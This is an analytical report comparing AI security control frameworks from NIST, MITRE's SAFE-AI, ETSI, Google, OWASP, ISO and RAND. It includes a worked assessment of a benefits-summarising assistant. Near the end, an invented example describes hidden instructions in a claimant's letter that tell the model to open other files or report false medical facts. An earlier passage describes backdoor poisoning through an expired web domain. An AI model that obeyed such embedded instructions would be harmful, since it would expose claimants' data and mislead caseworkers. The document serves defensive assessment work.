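The first overlay covers two uses of predictive AI, predictive maintenance and recruitment. In maintenance, a model analyzes sensor data, predicts equipment failures and creates work orders. The organization updates the model based on which repairs prove necessary. In recruitment, a model scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the initial screening. The organization updates this model after interviews and hires. Each case includes a model on the organization's premises and one that a third party hosts in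 the cloud.

The two cases differ in who controls the input. An attacker who wants to mislead the maintenance model must first tamper with a sensor or get into the organization's data, whereas anyone can send the recruitment model a résumé, and applicants have a motive to write whatever will raise their score. If a misleading résumé leads to a hire, it may also influence the next version of the model. The same control, information input validation (SI-10), is therefore much harder to apply effectively in recruitment. As with SAFE-AI, neither case includes a test of whether the hiring model is fair, although the entry on impact analyses (CM-4) warns that a small configuration change could introduce bias.

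### What the worked examples add

The outline makes some progress on evasion, for which SAFE-AI lists no control on the model itself. Four of the examples cite the taxonomy's code for evasion. The most useful is an enhancement on quality metrics (SA-15(1)), under which a developer defines quality measures and checks its work against them. NIST suggests that these measures can include benchmarks for resilience against known attacks, and it does not expect organizations to deploy a model that misses its targets.

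This lets SP 800-53 cover evasion testing without a new control, so the gap in the catalog is narrower than it appears in SAFE-AI's matrix. A gap remains because the organization chooses both the attacks and the passing score. For example, a developer could test a road-sign classifier only against slightly blurred photographs and report success. NIST has invited reviewers to propose controls that SP 800-53 lacks, so the final overlay could contain a more specific one.

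Six of the eleven examples go beyond the moderate baseline, and three of those six concern the developer's work: threat modeling (SA-11(2)), quality metrics, and the reuse of information about threats and vulnerabilities (SA-15(8)). NIST assumes that developers apply consistent methods whether the model comes from inside the organization or from a vendor. I doubt this holds in practice, and a buyer can't judge a vendor's threat model without seeing it. The buyer can require evidence in the contract, but only if the vendor is willing to provide it.

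Another example would not carry over to language models. NIST recommends detecting unauthorized commands (SI-3(8)) by checking incoming data for system commands, much as defenders look for SQL injection. That is sensible for sensor readings, which should be numbers in a known range, but it would miss an injected prompt in plain English. Organizations that use language models therefore can't simply use the predictive overlay while they wait for their own.

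The outline also has mistakes like those in SAFE-AI. The entry on denial of service (SC-5(3)) cites only the code for model extraction, which is a different attack. The entry on automated monitoring (SI-4(2)) discusses poisoning and evasion but cites only the same code. Such errors are forgivable in an outline, but anyone who sorts the controls by attack code would get the wrong list.

### Comparison with SAFE-AI

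| | SAFE-AI | COSAiS outline |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | Mainly MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2e2025 |
| Unit of mapping | A threat, with controls for each of four system elements | A control for one use case, with lifecycle stages and attack codes |
| Assumed baseline | None; the control list shows which baselines contain each control | Moderate, already implemented |
| Types of AI | All in one matrix | A separate overlay for each type |

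Because of these differences, each document is quicker to use for some questions than for others. An assessor looking for defenses against data poisoning can find the row in SAFE-AI, but would have to search the outline for every entry with the right code. For an engineer responsible for access control, the outline is quicker because it puts the guidance on AC-6 in a single entry, while SAFE-AI spreads the control over ten rows. A searchable database would remove much of this difference, and NIST plans to release the finished overlays in several data formats.

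The choice of source also affects coverage. ATLAS follows an attacker's whole operation, including steps against ordinary IT, whereas NIST's taxonomy concentrates on attacks on machine learning. NIST can use the narrower source because it assumes that conventional security is already in place. However, it has not kept strictly to the taxonomy. Its outline names another 48 controls that it may include, ranging from differential privacy (SI-19(6)) to automatic voltage controls (PE-9(2)), which apply to any data center.

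Four of those 48 come from the family on processing personal information, which SAFE-AI leaves out. They include consent (PT-4) and rules for special categories of personal data (PT-7), both relevant to a system that reads résumés. Incident response is missing again. MeriTalk, in its coverage of the concept paper, reports that NIST assumes organizations already have it. But a plan for a stolen laptop doesn't cover how to recognize a poisoned model or which earlier version is safe to restore. NIST thinks least privilege needs AI-specific explanation even though every moderate-impact system already has it, and the same argument applies to incident response.

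### The missing drafts

NIST hoped to publish a first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it promised drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A by the third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. As of early December 2026, the project's page listed neither draft, and the newest overlay text there was still the January outline. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources", but that date now looks optimistic.

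NIST is still working on AI security in general. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a separate draft, SP 800-239, on which NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. In November, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor to AI 100-2e2025, with comments due by 18 December. The new draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and, according to NIST (2026), has a separate index for them. The overlays' entries cite codes from the 2025 edition, so NIST will have to update the references or publish overlays tied to an older taxonomy.

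The delay does not put any agency in breach, because NIST does not require organizations to use the overlays. Agencies must still implement their ordinary baselines, and they can use SAFE-AI and the January outline together. For instance, an agency could choose controls from SAFE-AI's matrix and take the scanning schedule for RA-5 from the outline. It should record such choices as its own tailoring decisions, because neither document is official federal policy. A supplier's claim of "COSAiS compliance" means little until there is a finished overlay.

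Organizations that use language models have the longest wait for relevant overlays, because prompt injection belongs mainly in IR 8605B and IR 8605D, and NIST did not plan to issue either volume first. Pillitteri and Vassilev have already sketched the generative use case, in which staff use an LLM to write summaries or analyze data, and the model may draw on internal documents, the web or both. The source matters because anyone can plant an instruction on a web page, while an attacker usually needs some kind of access to alter an internal document. For now, SAFE-AI's two imperfect rows on prompt injection are more useful to these organizations than anything in the COSAiS outline.

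### The Cyber AI Profile and SP 800-218A

The overlays grew out of another NIST project, the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596). NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* says that feedback at a workshop on the profile led to the decision to write guidance focused on implementation. The profile is more general. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide that organizes security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile adds AI-related considerations and proposed priorities to the outcomes under each function, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

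*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the part on securing AI systems overlaps with the overlays. According to *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026), one recommendation in that part is that the relevant teams understand which business outcomes rely on AI and can respond when the AI makes errors. A manager can use this to set priorities, but an assessor would need something more specific, such as a control that sets out who must respond and how soon.

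Seven of the profile's nine authors work at MITRE, so the organization behind SAFE-AI also plays a large part in NIST's guidance. The draft of 16 December 2025 is an "initial preliminary draft", with comments due by 30 January 2026. Farmer (2026), in *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, expected an initial public draft to follow, but none seems to have appeared, so the profile is also unfinished.

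SP 800-218A, by contrast, has been final since July 2024. It adapts the practices in NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI and powerful general-purpose models. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as identifying the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for protecting them. It is mainly for people who build models, whereas most of the planned overlays are for organizations that use them.

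IR 8605C is supposed to map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and to NIST's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1). With such a mapping, an agency could ask a vendor for evidence about a development practice and count it toward a control in its own security plan. NIST will produce this mapping, too, only if resources allow. Until it exists, a developer can follow SP 800-218A, but each customer has to work out for itself which SP 800-53 controls the developer's evidence supports.

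## How do other frameworks spread controls over the AI lifecycle?

Frameworks written outside the US government recommend many of the same safeguards as SAFE-AI and NIST's outline but sort them differently, which affects who notices when one is missing. For example, a rule that only a few named people may edit a training dataset comes under data in a framework organized by *component*. In one organized by *lifecycle stage*, it comes under development, so a project manager sees it before training starts. A framework organized by *responsibility* assigns it to whoever controls the data, possibly another company. One organized by *strength of attacker* addresses how strictly to enforce the rule, since a password may stop an amateur but not a foreign intelligence service.

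SAFE-AI divides the work by component, and NIST's outline labels its controls by stage. Most other frameworks combine two or more of these divisions.

### Stages and roles: the UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government intended its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) partly as a draft for a global standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three standards organizations that the EU officially recognizes. In April 2025, ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles that expand into 72 items an organization can track (ETSI, 2025). According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), a consultation through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries then led to a full European Standard, EN 304 223. Its text, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and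 Systems* (2025), is version 2.1.1, dated December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

The UK government has promised to align its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) with the standard. The page that hosts the code showed no update as of May 2026, but this matters little because most provisions are almost identically worded.

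ETSI sorts the 72 provisions into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. By my count, design has 26 provisions and development has 31, which leaves 15 for the last three phases, including two for end of life. However, the phases are only a rough guide to when someone has to act. The development phase includes both testing before deployment and warning users before a model update. The deployment phase contains only duties to inform and support users, so an engineer preparing a launch would not find access control there.

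The division by role is more useful. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system, *System Operators* deploy and maintain it, and *Data Custodians* control the data's permissions and integrity. The standard also covers *End-users* and *Affected Entities*. ETSI and the UK government define the last group as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, presumably meaning those indirectly affected.

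Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that answers health questions and books appointments. The vendor is the Developer and the hospital is the System Operator. The hospital is probably also the Data Custodian for its patient records. If it fine-tunes the model on those records, it has adapted a model, so it also becomes a Developer and has to document its training data. A hospital could easily miss this if it thinks of fine-tuning as configuration. If the hospital buys through a reseller, it may have to get its evidence from the original developer, because the UK government says companies that sell models without developing or deploying them are probably outside the code.

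ETSI also specifies who must be told about residual risk, which SAFE-AI describes threat by threat. Developers must tell System Operators about threats they can't resolve, and System Operators must tell End-users. No known defense stops every prompt injection, so this duty should apply to practically every vendor of a language model. An assessor could ask the hospital for the vendor's warning and record a finding if the hospital never received one.

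The standard also covers incidents, which SAFE-AI's control list and NIST's outline leave out. Developers and System Operators must create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system.

Some provisions are much easier for an assessor to test than others. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. I count 49 provisions with at least one requirement and 23 with only recommendations. Three of the four provisions on monitoring and four of the five on human responsibility are recommendations.

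Some of the requirements are easy to check. For example, developers must release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A customer can recompute the hash and compare it with the one the developer released. The standard also requires systems to be designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it doesn't list the attacks or set a tolerable failure rate. Nobody can meet this requirement with current defenses if it is read literally. ETSI concedes elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

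ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to meet the standard's provisions. A companion conformance specification, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to evaluate a system against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without an agreed procedure, two competent assessors could both read the standard correctly and still disagree on whether the same chatbot withstands attacks. ETSI (2026) has also announced a report, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles to generative AI. Its scope goes well beyond attacks on a system, covering deepfakes, misinformation and copyright as well as confidentiality.

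### Components: Google's framework and the Coalition's risk map

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), published in June 2023, originally had six broad elements, such as extending threat detection and response to AI. These are sensible goals for a security department, but an assessor can't check them as written.

Google's later risk map is closer to SAFE-AI. It divides a system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and places 15 risks across these parts. For each risk, it shows where it enters the system, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it, which can be three different places. Poisoned examples, for instance, enter with the data but may become visible only when the model gives a strange answer. SAFE-AI's columns show where to apply controls, but they don't trace a threat from one element to the next.

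The entry for data poisoning includes cleaning the training data, restricting access to it, and keeping an inventory of data and models. Google assigns this work to *model creators* rather than *model consumers*, who build applications with a model. This two-way split is simpler than ETSI's five groups but harder to apply to an organization that buys a model and then fine-tunes it. The controls are brief descriptions without thresholds, so each organization has to decide how much cleaning is enough.

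In 2025, Google donated the data behind its map to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS and is developing its own risk map as an open project. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a separate paper by the coalition, explains that a conventional application keeps sensitive information in specific places in memory, while what a model has learned is spread across its weights. This makes any division by component less tidy than it looks. An organization can easily delete a poisoned record from a dataset, but the record's effect stays in any model already trained on it. The data problem has then become a model problem, for which a different team may be responsible.

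### Cross-indexed lists: the Cloud Security Alliance and ISO/IEC 27090

Another approach is to index each control in several ways. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 as an extension of its older matrix for cloud services. The first release contained 243 controls in 18 domains. Each control is a short statement of what an organization should do, followed by columns that show its owner, the technology layers it concerns, the lifecycle stages it applies to and the threats it addresses. The stages run from preparation to retirement of the service.

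The matrix's most distinctive feature is its ownership columns, which separate the cloud provider, the company that supplies the model, the company that connects models to other services, and the company that builds the final application. A startup whose product calls someone else's model in someone else's data center can filter the matrix for its own share of the work. SAFE-AI similarly advises establishing which parts of a control an outside AI provider performs, but the matrix already sets out much of that division. This division is only a starting point, because the contract between two companies may assign the work differently. Companies can also base private assurance schemes on the matrix.

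ISO/IEC 27090 is the newest of these documents. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary on the standard, dates the start of work to 2022 and publication to October 2026. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. It gives each about a page, describing the threat, its possible consequences and how to detect and mitigate an attack. Annex A maps the attacks to lifecycle stages and to *assets*, the things that need protection, such as training data and models.

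This arrangement suits someone who has to explain to a manager why poisoning matters before asking for money to prevent it. It's less useful to an assessor, because ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance rather than requirements that an organization can pass or fail. IsecT also criticizes its focus on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries, which largely leaves out accidents, design flaws and insiders. SAFE-AI covers both accidents and insiders, so an organization that switched to the ISO standard would lose some of that coverage.

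Agreement among these frameworks is weaker evidence than it may appear. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) says on the site of its guide, the *AI Exchange*, that the guide helped shape ISO/IEC 27090. ETSI lists the same guide among its references, along with MITRE ATLAS, Google's framework and NIST's taxonomy of attacks. When five documents recommend cleaning the training data, they may be repeating one another's judgment, so their agreement doesn't amount to five independent findings that it works.

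### Levels: OWASP's verification standard and RAND's report

OWASP has a separate document for people who test systems, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. The current version, 1.0, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. The chapters are organized by technical subject, such as training data, input validation, supply chains and monitoring. They don't strictly follow the lifecycle, but the requirements cover it from data collection to retirement.

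OWASP explains its numbering with a sample entry, C9.4.3, which reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can test this by comparing the schedule with the dates on which the credentials changed. But a testable requirement can still be weak. Here the organization chooses the rotation interval, which determines how much protection it gets, and even a schedule of once every ten years would comply.

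Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems and those that handle personal data, and Level 3 is for uses such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, but each organization chooses its own level, because the standard deliberately includes no method of risk assessment. Organizations have to assess risk separately, for example under NIST's RMF.

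OWASP doesn't divide the requirements among developers, operators and data custodians, but it suggests that buyers cite individual requirements when they evaluate vendors. Buyers should include the version number (v1.0-C9.4.3), because the identifiers may change in later versions. A companion wiki describes the threats each requirement addresses, the steps and evidence for auditing it, and the maturity of the available tools. Assessors may find the wiki as useful as the standard, since it lists what to check.

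The levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, start from the attacker. The report deals with the theft of weights, which would give the thief a working copy of a model that may have been very expensive to train. Its five security levels correspond to five kinds of opponent:

| Level | The developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
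| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state-level hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations by the most capable of these organizations |

The developer of the model has to act at every security level. Nevo and colleagues recommend, among other things, moving all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. An assessor can check both by counting the systems and the people. It is much harder to verify that a company has reached a given level. Hired testers can show that a company is below SL4 by stealing the weights, but if they fail, a better-funded team might still succeed.

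RAND's scale is based on who is likely to attempt a breach, whereas NIST's baselines are based on how much harm one would do. A developer needs both kinds of information. A small hospital's patient database can be a high-impact system without interesting any foreign government, while a leading company's model weights may interest several. The RAND report contains little about retiring a model, because how the owner does this doesn't matter to a thief.

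### One poisoned web page, from collection to retirement

Data poisoning is a good test of these divisions because the damage may begin long before anyone notices, and outside the victim's systems. Suppose a company trains a customer-support model on public web pages, and an attacker has bought an expired domain on the company's list of sources. The attacker posts a page containing a few hundred examples designed to plant a backdoor.

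SAFE-AI's row on data poisoning lists these controls:

| Element | Controls |
|---|---|
| Environment | Boundary protection (SC-7), protection of data in transit (SC-8) |
| AI platform | None |
| AI model | SC-8 |
| AI data | Actions permitted without identification (AC-14), least functionality (CM-7), SC-8, system monitoring (SI-4), information input validation (SI-10) |

At *collection*, SC-7 protects the boundary of the company's network and SC-8 prevents anyone from altering data in transit. Both help against an intruder, but neither stops the attacker's page, because an encrypted connection delivers it unchanged.

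ETSI assumes that some poisoned data will get into training sets and that developers will discover it only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires developers to document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. The date matters because a harmless page may be poisoned after its domain changes owners. Because these details are only recommended, a developer that wrote "public web data, 2025" could argue that it had met the requirement, even though the record would be useless in an investigation.

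In the next stage, *preparation*, SAFE-AI's SI-10, Google's data cleaning and ETSI's required "checks and sanitisation" all address the same task. Kressel and colleagues identify its main weakness in their note on residual risk. An organization often judges new data against data it believes to be sound, but that baseline may be incomplete or unrepresentative. A few hundred well-written fake support questions may look no different from the real ones.

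Data can also be corrupted after it reaches the company. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists maliciously modified data as a risk both when an organization collects and processes data and when it builds the model. For *training*, ETSI requires a dedicated environment with technical separation and least privilege, which makes it harder for an intruder or a dishonest employee to change the examples. SAFE-AI's row omits least privilege and lists no controls for the platform, even though the platform includes the software that loads the data. Google's entry on poisoning covers that software by calling for machine-learning tools that are secure by default.

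If the model keeps learning from its users, an attacker can send it poisoned messages directly instead of going through a web page, as the spammers did with Gmail's filter. ETSI requires developers to repeat their checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. Developers that let outsiders use a model through an API, an interface for other programs, must also have controls against attacks by that route. ETSI's example is a limit on the rate of access, which would stop an attacker from poisoning a model quickly, though a patient attacker could stay below the limit.

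ETSI requires security testing before release and recommends that independent testers with relevant skills do it. OWASP is more useful to auditors. Its first chapter covers the integrity and traceability of training data, and its wiki sets out evidence to collect. Even so, ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor.

In *operation*, SAFE-AI's SI-4 and the log analysis ETSI recommends can catch poisoning that worsens a model's overall performance, but they may reveal a backdoor only after it has caused harm. ETSI specifically cites poisoning as a reason to look for unexpected behavior over time.

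Now suppose a researcher reports the malicious domain. If the company kept the recommended records, it can search them for the address and date. ETSI also requires an inventory of assets and their dependencies, so the company should be able to find every model trained on the affected dataset. ETSI recommends being able to restore a "known good state", but if the page was in the data from the beginning, no such state exists and the company would have to remove the page and retrain. SAFE-AI's row contains no control for tracing a source or recovering a model, although other rows of the matrix cover provenance and backup.

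At *retirement*, ETSI requires the developer or operator to involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. A similar rule applies when either of them transfers a model or its training data to someone else, which ETSI says is to stop security problems spreading between systems. The UK government added the end-of-life principle after consultation, and NIST's outline has no equivalent.

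But if the company destroys its source records along with the model, it can't check them when someone reports another malicious domain a year later. That would matter if a newer model had used the same data. I think the company should delete the data but keep the list of addresses, dates and affected models for as long as any successor is in use. ETSI seems to allow this, since it requires deletion only of "applicable" data.

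ISO/IEC 27090 can help at the start of the process because its annex shows which lifecycle stages and assets a poisoning attack concerns, and its entry on poisoning describes the consequences. However, it covers insider threats weakly, which is a drawback for the training stage. RAND's security levels offer hardly any protection from a malicious page in the training data, because a developer could guard its model weights well enough to reach SL5 and still train the model on whatever the attacker published.

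### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Version or date | Main division | Who must act | Can an assessor test it? | What it contributes on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | April 2025 | Component | The organization that runs the system | Yes, through SP 800-53 procedures, with AI-specific questions added | Protection of data in transit |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | January 2025; V2.1.1, December 2025 | Stage and role | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Partly; some requirements have no measurable threshold | Source records, separate training environment, disposal |
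| Google's risk map, now also with the Coalition for Secure AI | SAIF 2023; data donated 2025 | Component | Model creators and consumers | Only after the organization sets its own criteria | Where poison enters and becomes visible; secure tools |
| AI Controls Matrix | First released July 2025 | Several at once | Each company in the cloud supply chain | Partly; the organization has to fill in the details | A list of relevant controls for each owner |
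| ISO/IEC 27090 | October 2026 | Threat, with stages and assets in an annex | Organizations that develop or use AI | No; it is guidance | Consequences, and the assets affected |
| OWASP AISVS | 1.0 | Technical subject and level | Whoever builds, buys or tests the system | Yes, though some requirements demand little | Audit steps and evidence |
| RAND security levels | May 2024 | Strength of attacker | The model's developer | Single measures yes, a whole level hardly | Almost nothing; it concerns theft |

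## How is a framework used when a government system is assessed and authorized?

An agency using SAFE-AI has to work it into the documents it already writes for every system. These documents go from the team that runs the system to the assessors, and then to the official who decides whether it may operate. Kressel and colleagues do not describe a completed assessment, so the following example is invented.

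Claimants send letters, forms and medical reports to a federal agency that pays disability benefits, and an AI assistant summarizes each document for a caseworker. A cloud provider hosts the language model. The agency wrote the program that sends each document to the model and displays the summary, as well as a plugin that lets the model look up the claimant's earlier letters. The agency rates the system as moderate impact.

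### The paper trail

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System security plan | The agency team that owns the system | What belongs to the system, which controls apply, and who carries out each part |
| Security assessment plan | The assessors | What they will check and how, including SAFE-AI's questions |
| Security assessment report | The assessors | A finding for each control they checked |
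| Plan of action and milestones (POA&M) | The agency team | Each remaining weakness, with a repair and a date |
| Authorization decision | The authorizing official | Permission or refusal, with any conditions and an end date |

Mistakes in the security plan carry over into later documents. If the plan describes the assistant as "a summarization service" and leaves out the plugin, the assessors may never ask which files the plugin can open. Kressel and colleagues want the plan to address SAFE-AI's threats along with the usual risks. Insecure plugins are one of those threats, so a team that works through the matrix should notice the omission.

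After the assessors report, the agency repairs what it can, and the assessors check the repaired controls again. The POA&M covers what is left.

### Examine, interview and test

SP 800-53A, NIST's companion to the control catalog, gives assessors three methods. They can *examine* policies, settings and logs, *interview* the people who run the system, and *test* the system by using it and comparing what it does with what it should do. To check least privilege (AC-6) on the plugin, an assessor could read its list of permissions, interview an engineer about who approves changes to the list, and then use the plugin's account to try to open a file it shouldn't be able to reach. The engineer may describe a rule without knowing that a colleague has switched it off. The list would show that change, but only trying to open the file shows whether the system enforces the list.

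SAFE-AI mainly supplies interview questions. Its Appendix E sorts these "canned interview questions" by control and system element, and gives each an expected answer with blanks for details such as methods, policies and frequencies. One entry, on internal connections (CA-9), requests documents from the agency, which an assessor could then examine. But most entries call only for conversation, even where the control is itself a test. For penetration testing (CA-8), the questions cover how often testers attack the system and what they attack, but not what they found.

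Some of the expected answers set a standard. For example, records of access to a model (AU-3) should include at least the time, the person and the action, and a risk assessment (RA-3) should estimate the likelihood and effects of an attack. Many others have a blank that the agency can fill with anything. One question under developer configuration management (SA-10) is how the system audits its predictions for fairness, and the agency can answer by naming a method without giving the results.

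A few of SAFE-AI's questions don't address the control they are meant to assess. AC-7 limits failed logins, but its questions concern simultaneous sessions, idle users and deepfakes. CM-14 requires an agency to verify a component's digital signature before installing it, but its only question is how the agency installs patches. An agency could answer it fully and still install unsigned software. Assessors should use SAFE-AI's questions to start the discussion and take the formal checks from SP 800-53A. They will also have to design their own tests of the model's behavior.

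### Hybrid controls

When a system relies on an outside AI service, most of the controls on that service are *hybrid*, according to Kressel and colleagues. The provider carries out one part and the agency the rest, and the agency has to establish the exact division when it allocates controls and writes the security plan. For the assistant, the division might look like this:

| Control | The provider's part | The agency's part |
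|---|---|---|
| Access restrictions for change (CM-5) | Limits who can alter or replace the model | Limits who can alter the plugin and the instructions sent with each document |
| Audit record review (AU-6) | Looks for break-ins at the hosting service | Looks at which files the plugin opened, and for whom |
| Protection of information at rest (SC-28) | Encrypts any documents that it keeps | Encrypts the original letters and the summaries |
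| Notification agreements (SR-8) | Warns of a compromise or a new model version | Writes this duty into the contract and acts on the warnings |

Some evidence can be missing from both the provider's records and the agency's. For example, the provider may record that a request arrived, and the agency may record that the plugin opened a file, without either recording what the model asked the plugin to do. An investigator would need that information to find out whether a letter had manipulated the model.

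Inheriting controls can save an agency a great deal of work. Carroll (2026) writes in *Outpaced*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that an application built for one of the government's pre-secured platforms can inherit more than 80 percent of its required controls. But the shared services she lists include firewalls, identity management, logging and patching, none of which would stop a model from following instructions in a claimant's letter. The agency may therefore remain responsible for only a few controls, but those may cover most of the AI-specific risk.

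### The controls for three threats

SAFE-AI's matrix lists these controls for three threats that matter to the assistant:

| Threat | Environment | AI platform | AI model | AI data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | None | AC-6, AU-6, CM-5, SI-3, SI-4, SI-10 | None | None |
| Supply chain of the model | None | SR-1, SR-3 to SR-6, SR-8, SR-11 | SR-1 to SR-6, SR-8, PM-30 | SR-1 to SR-3, SR-6, SR-8 |
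| Sensitive information disclosure | AC-4, AC-4(25), AC-6, AC-21, AC-24, PL-8, PM-7, PM-18 | AC-4, AC-4(25), AC-6, AC-21, AC-23, AC-24, AU-6, SC-28, SI-7 | AC-4, AC-4(25), AC-6, SC-4, SC-8, SC-28, SI-7, SI-20 | AC-4, AC-4(25), AC-6, AC-21, SC-4, SC-8, SC-28, SI-7, SI-20 |

Three of the matrix's 40 threats account for 28 different controls and 60 entries. In Carroll's hypothetical example, an assessor has one to two weeks to assess a whole system, so a team has to decide which entries to test and which it can settle by asking a question.

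### A letter that manipulates the model

Someone could hide instructions in a letter, in white text on a white background, that tell the model to open another claimant's file or to report that a doctor has confirmed the disability. For control AC-6 on the platform, SAFE-AI has the assessor ask "what limitations are implemented to prevent the chat plugin from accessing sensitive information?"

A weak answer, such as "Role-based limitations are implemented," fills the blank in the template but gives the assessor nothing to check. In a strong answer, the engineer explains that the plugin has its own account, which can open only the file that the caseworker has on screen and can't change or send anything. The case number comes from the caseworker's session, never from the model. The engineer also provides the list of permissions.

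The assessors then test the assistant by writing 20 letters with planted instructions and submitting each one ten times, because the model can respond differently to the same letter. The plugin does not open another claimant's file in any of the 200 runs, but in 14 of them the summary repeats a planted falsehood about a doctor. Nine of those 14 runs used letters with hidden text, and five used letters with ordinary visible sentences.

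The assessors mark AC-6 as satisfied and information input validation (SI-10) as "other than satisfied", SP 800-53A's term for a failed check. The agency changes its program to discard text that a caseworker couldn't see, and the assessors repeat the test. The hidden instructions no longer work, so SI-10 now passes. The visible instructions still succeed in five of the 200 runs.

The file-access result is also more reliable than the rate of one in 40. Ordinary code blocks access to other files, so a cleverly worded letter shouldn't get around it. The rate applies only to these 20 letters, and an attacker who tries many wordings may succeed much more often. The authorizing official accepts this residual risk on condition that caseworkers read the original document before they decide a claim.

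### A model that the agency can't inspect

The agency can't look inside the provider's model, so its evidence about the supply chain is mostly documents. Under the supply chain risk management strategy control (PM-30), SAFE-AI includes a question about how the agency manages risk throughout a model's life, from development to disposal. According to a note beside the template answer, the strategy should define which risks are acceptable.

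A strong answer gives the model's name and version, cites a contract clause requiring 30 days' notice of any change, and includes the provider's account of where the training data came from. It also states what the agency will refuse, such as a model whose original developer is unknown. An answer is weak if it says only that the provider is a well-known company that already works for the government, because that doesn't identify the model, which the provider could replace overnight.

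In this case, the provider agrees to give notice but won't describe its training data beyond "public and licensed sources". The assessors record a finding under provenance (SR-4). The agency can't fix this alone, so it commits in its POA&M to asking again when the contract comes up for renewal. Until then, the official has to accept the risk that someone has planted a backdoor in the model. A fuller description from the provider would have reduced this risk but not removed it, because a trusted supplier may be compromised without knowing it, as Kressel and colleagues point out.

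SR-4 is one of the controls missing from all of NIST's baselines. If the agency had used only the moderate baseline, without SAFE-AI, its assessors might have recorded no finding about provenance. The report would then look better for the same system, so an official who compares systems by number of findings may favor the less careful agency.

### What happens to the documents

The letters contain diagnoses and bank details, which could leak from the provider's storage, or from the model if the provider trains it on what customers send. SAFE-AI's questions on information sharing (AC-21) include "How is data sanitized to prevent the disclosure of sensitive information?" The question is in the column for training data, but an assessor can also ask it about the letters.

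A strong answer is that the program replaces Social Security and bank account numbers with placeholders before a document leaves the agency, and that the contract forbids the provider from training on documents or keeping copies. The less specific "Data is sanitized by automated tools" would also complete the template.

The assessors examine the provider's settings and see that it keeps every document for 30 days to look for abuse of its service. They record a finding under information flow enforcement (AC-4) because the agency never approved this storage. The provider needs 60 days to move the agency to a service that keeps no copies, and the POA&M records that deadline. Until then, the official allows the assistant to process forms but not medical reports.

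Some risk will remain after the move. The agency can't replace everything sensitive with placeholders, because the model must receive a diagnosis to summarize it. Kressel and colleagues expect any complex AI system to have some routes to disclosure that go unnoticed, so they recommend continuous monitoring.

### The decision

The authorizing official reads the security plan, the assessment report and the POA&M together. Outside contractors may carry out the assessment, but Carroll explains that only a government official can accept the risk under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, the law behind the process. An authorization can last up to three years, but the official here grants one year, subject to the conditions on caseworkers and medical reports.

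A new version of the model during that year would undermine much of the evidence. Agencies must document significant changes and may have to resubmit them for review, but Carroll finds that "significant" has no precise definition. The official can avoid disputes over the term by setting a rule in advance, such as requiring the agency to rerun the 200 tests on every new version and stop using the assistant if more than five succeed.

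If the assessors had only asked SAFE-AI's questions, they could have recorded all the strong answers and missed both the hidden text and the stored documents.

### The Defense Department's guide

The Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, has its own AI guidance. Version 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) covers AI systems that the department operates or that contractors operate for it. Each part of the department can decide how to apply the guide's recommendations, but every system still needs an assessment and an authorization.

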